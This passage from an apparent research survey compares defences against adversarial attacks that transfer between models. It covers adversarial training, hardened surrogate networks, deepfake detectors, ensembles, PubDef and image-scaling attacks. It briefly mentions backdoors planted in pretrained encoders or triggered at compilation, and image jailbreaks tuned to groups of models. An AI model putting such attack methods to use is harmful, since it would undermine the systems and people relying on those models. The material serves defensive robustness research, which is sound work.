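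The poor results on the new dataset, Celeb-DF, partly reflect errors that the detectors would have made without an attack. The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, and the undefended detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF than on the original dataset. Given one fake and one genuine face, they scored the fake as more suspicious about 95% of the time on the original dataset and 80% on Celeb-DF. But these errors can't explain why some training raised the success rate, because the hardened detectors did slightly better than the undefended ones on unaltered Celeb-DF images.

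PGD training with several surrogates has a published mitigation rate of 18.9% across designs on the new dataset. This makes the defence look better than it was, because a fall from 55.8% to 54.1% is a relative reduction of only 3%. The 18.9% is probably an average of separate mitigation rates, which gives large relative changes in weak attacks as much weight as changes in strong ones.

DUMBer changed the surrogate's training data, while the deepfake study changed only the test images. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether a change of dataset weakens the defence.

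Adversarial training can still work on unfamiliar images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several domains and found that the robustness carried over to a domain left out of training. How well it carried over had little to do with how similar the images looked. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of hardened networks, found that networks with better resistance to attacks on CIFAR-10 also tended to have better resistance on variants of that dataset. Training on one dataset may be part of the problem for the deepfake detectors. Having too little data can also do harm. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves for a simple linear classifier that, with few examples, adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training.

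### Hardened networks as surrogates

An attacker can use a hardened network too. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs to resist attacks and compared them with ordinary versions. The main experiment used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The table shows how often the targets still gave the correct label, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

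| Surrogate | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made on hardened surrogates were stronger against both ordinary and hardened targets. An attacker who knew this would always choose a hardened surrogate, and a defender who expected that would do better with an ordinary network (26.58%) than a hardened one (13.16%).

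The attacks in this experiment were much stronger than those the networks had trained on, which changed each colour value by at most 2. Even a white-box attack limited to changes of 5 reduced the accuracy of one of the hardened targets, DenseNet201, to 9.71%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an attack is far stronger than the defence was designed to resist.

Awad and colleagues think that hardened networks rely more on meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and less on fine texture. If different networks share these features, attacks on them should transfer well. Their evidence is a set of images showing which pixels influenced a few networks. These images make the idea plausible but do not test it.

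*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), a larger study, found a different pattern at lower attack strengths. It tested nine attacks on 181 models, with colour limits of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Attackers did best when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 percentage points more than the best hardened surrogate did. Hardened surrogates did better against hardened targets, but the least effective of them led by only 4.6 points. The corresponding gaps on ImageNet were 25 and 1.7 points.

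The amount of hardening may explain the disagreement about ordinary targets. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that networks trained on mild attacks make better surrogates, and attributes this to a trade-off between a smooth loss and gradients similar to the target's. Training on mild attacks smooths the surrogate's loss, but training on stronger ones may make its gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. Awad and colleagues trained on mild attacks, whereas many of the networks in Fenaux and colleagues' study came from a public collection built to resist stronger attacks. Slightly hardened surrogates were already known to be useful. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes them as an accepted choice for targeted attacks and cites work from 2021.

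The type of training also matters. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, single-step training made a network a worse surrogate. Attacks made on the ordinary Inception-v3 caused Inception-v4 to make errors on 39.2% of images, compared with 31.1% for attacks made on the hardened Inception-v3. This fits their finding that single-step training makes a network's gradients less useful to an attacker.

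DUMBer and the deepfake study tested only attacks from undefended surrogates, so they probably overstate how well adversarial training would work against an attacker who adapts. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that using only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. They also conclude that a company can sometimes improve security by hiding whether it has hardened its model, since the attacker then can't choose a matching surrogate.

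### Matching the defence to the reason for transfer

Adversarial training changes what a model learns, so it is a sensible defence against attacks that transfer because models have learned similar things. It does much less against attacks that rely on a shared component, such as the scaler that shrinks images before they reach the classifier. An attacker can make an image that turns into a different picture when it is shrunk. A more robust classifier would not stop this, because it receives only the shrunken picture. Repairing the scaler would protect every model that uses it from this attack.

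Fine-tuning does not remove the backdoor that BadPre plants in an encoder, so developers would need to verify the encoder or replace it, whether the attack is labelled cross-model or cross-task.

The right way to verify a model depends on the flaw. Chen, Peng and colleagues hid backdoors that became active when the model was compiled. These backdoors left the labels of clean inputs unchanged, so comparing those labels before and after compilation would not reveal them. A tester would have to look for inputs with nearly tied scores or compare the numbers inside the network. Other backdoors, such as the hardware-triggered ones, rarely survive further training.

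The cross-hardware heading has the opposite problem, because it combines attacks that need different defences. To stop a profiling attack, a manufacturer has to make the chip's power draw reveal less about the key. To stop an attacker from blurring a camera's picture with sound, the manufacturer has to protect the motion sensors or check their readings. Training an object detector on blurred pictures might also help, but every other model that uses the camera would need the same training, and training can't recover details that the blur has removed.

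When an attacker tunes one attack to several targets (joint optimisation), one possible defence is to add a model that the attacker did not include. This would have stopped the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tuned to groups of eight models. But in Cao and colleagues' miniature road test, replacing only the LiDAR network hardly helped.

### Does variety among models help?

There is less evidence than one might expect that using models that learn different things stops attacks from transferring, as it should if attacks transfer because models learn similar things. Papernot and colleagues combined five learning techniques by vote and got only limited protection, although those techniques differ far more than two neural networks do.

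Researchers have also trained groups of networks to differ in their weaknesses, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the rest. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, both combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under the worst transfer attack and TRS kept 66.7%, compared with 68.8% for a single hardened network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, TRS did better than the single network (39.1% against 32.8%), but DVERGE, which was designed for CIFAR-10, was hard to train and kept only 2.1%.

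A defender can also use variety by choosing a model at random for each input. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four networks, each to resist attacks from a different public model, and treated the choice of network and attack as a game between defender and attacker. If both choose as well as possible, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%. But a single network trained on all four kinds of attack had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each.

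Variety therefore seems more useful in the training attacks than in the deployed models. In the deepfake study, for example, training on PGD attacks from several surrogates instead of one design cut the attack success rate across designs from 34.2% to 14.4%. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on attacks from three other networks instead of two, the worst error rate under transfer attacks fell only from 34.0% to 33.4%. They concluded that the main benefit came from using attacks that the network being trained could not weaken, and that variety added little.

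### The case for defending by dimension

PubDef is a good argument for designing a defence around one dimension. It defends only against attacks crafted on public models and used against a private one. It assumes the attacker can't train a surrogate or send the target many test queries. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that owners can deal with query-based attacks in other ways, such as limiting the number of queries.

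In tests with 24 public models and 11 attacks, PubDef kept about 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the worst attack, compared with 36% for the best hardened network of the same design. On unaltered images, PubDef scored 78.6%, compared with 80.4% for an undefended network and 63.0% for the hardened one. By aiming to resist fewer kinds of attack, PubDef avoided most of the accuracy loss that usually comes with adversarial training.

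The team could not tell which public models to train against just from knowing that the attack was cross-model, though. They found that how a public model had been trained mattered most, more than its architecture. So they divided the models into up to four groups (ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training, and training on corrupted images) and used one model from each. The choice depended on which models had similar weaknesses, and the six dimensions do not cover that.

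Starting with the dimension is also practical because it is easier to identify. When an attack on one product also works on another, the owner can see at once that the task or device has changed, but needs further tests to find out why the attack still works. While running those tests, the owner can restrict the affected product. The owner can also use the dimensions to decide where to test a chosen defence. In the deepfake study, for example, adversarial training seemed to be a good defence against learned similarity until the team changed the images.

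Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may not immediately need a robust model, because other design choices can avoid the risk without the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. For example, a service that accepts only images of the size its model uses has no scaler for an attacker to exploit.
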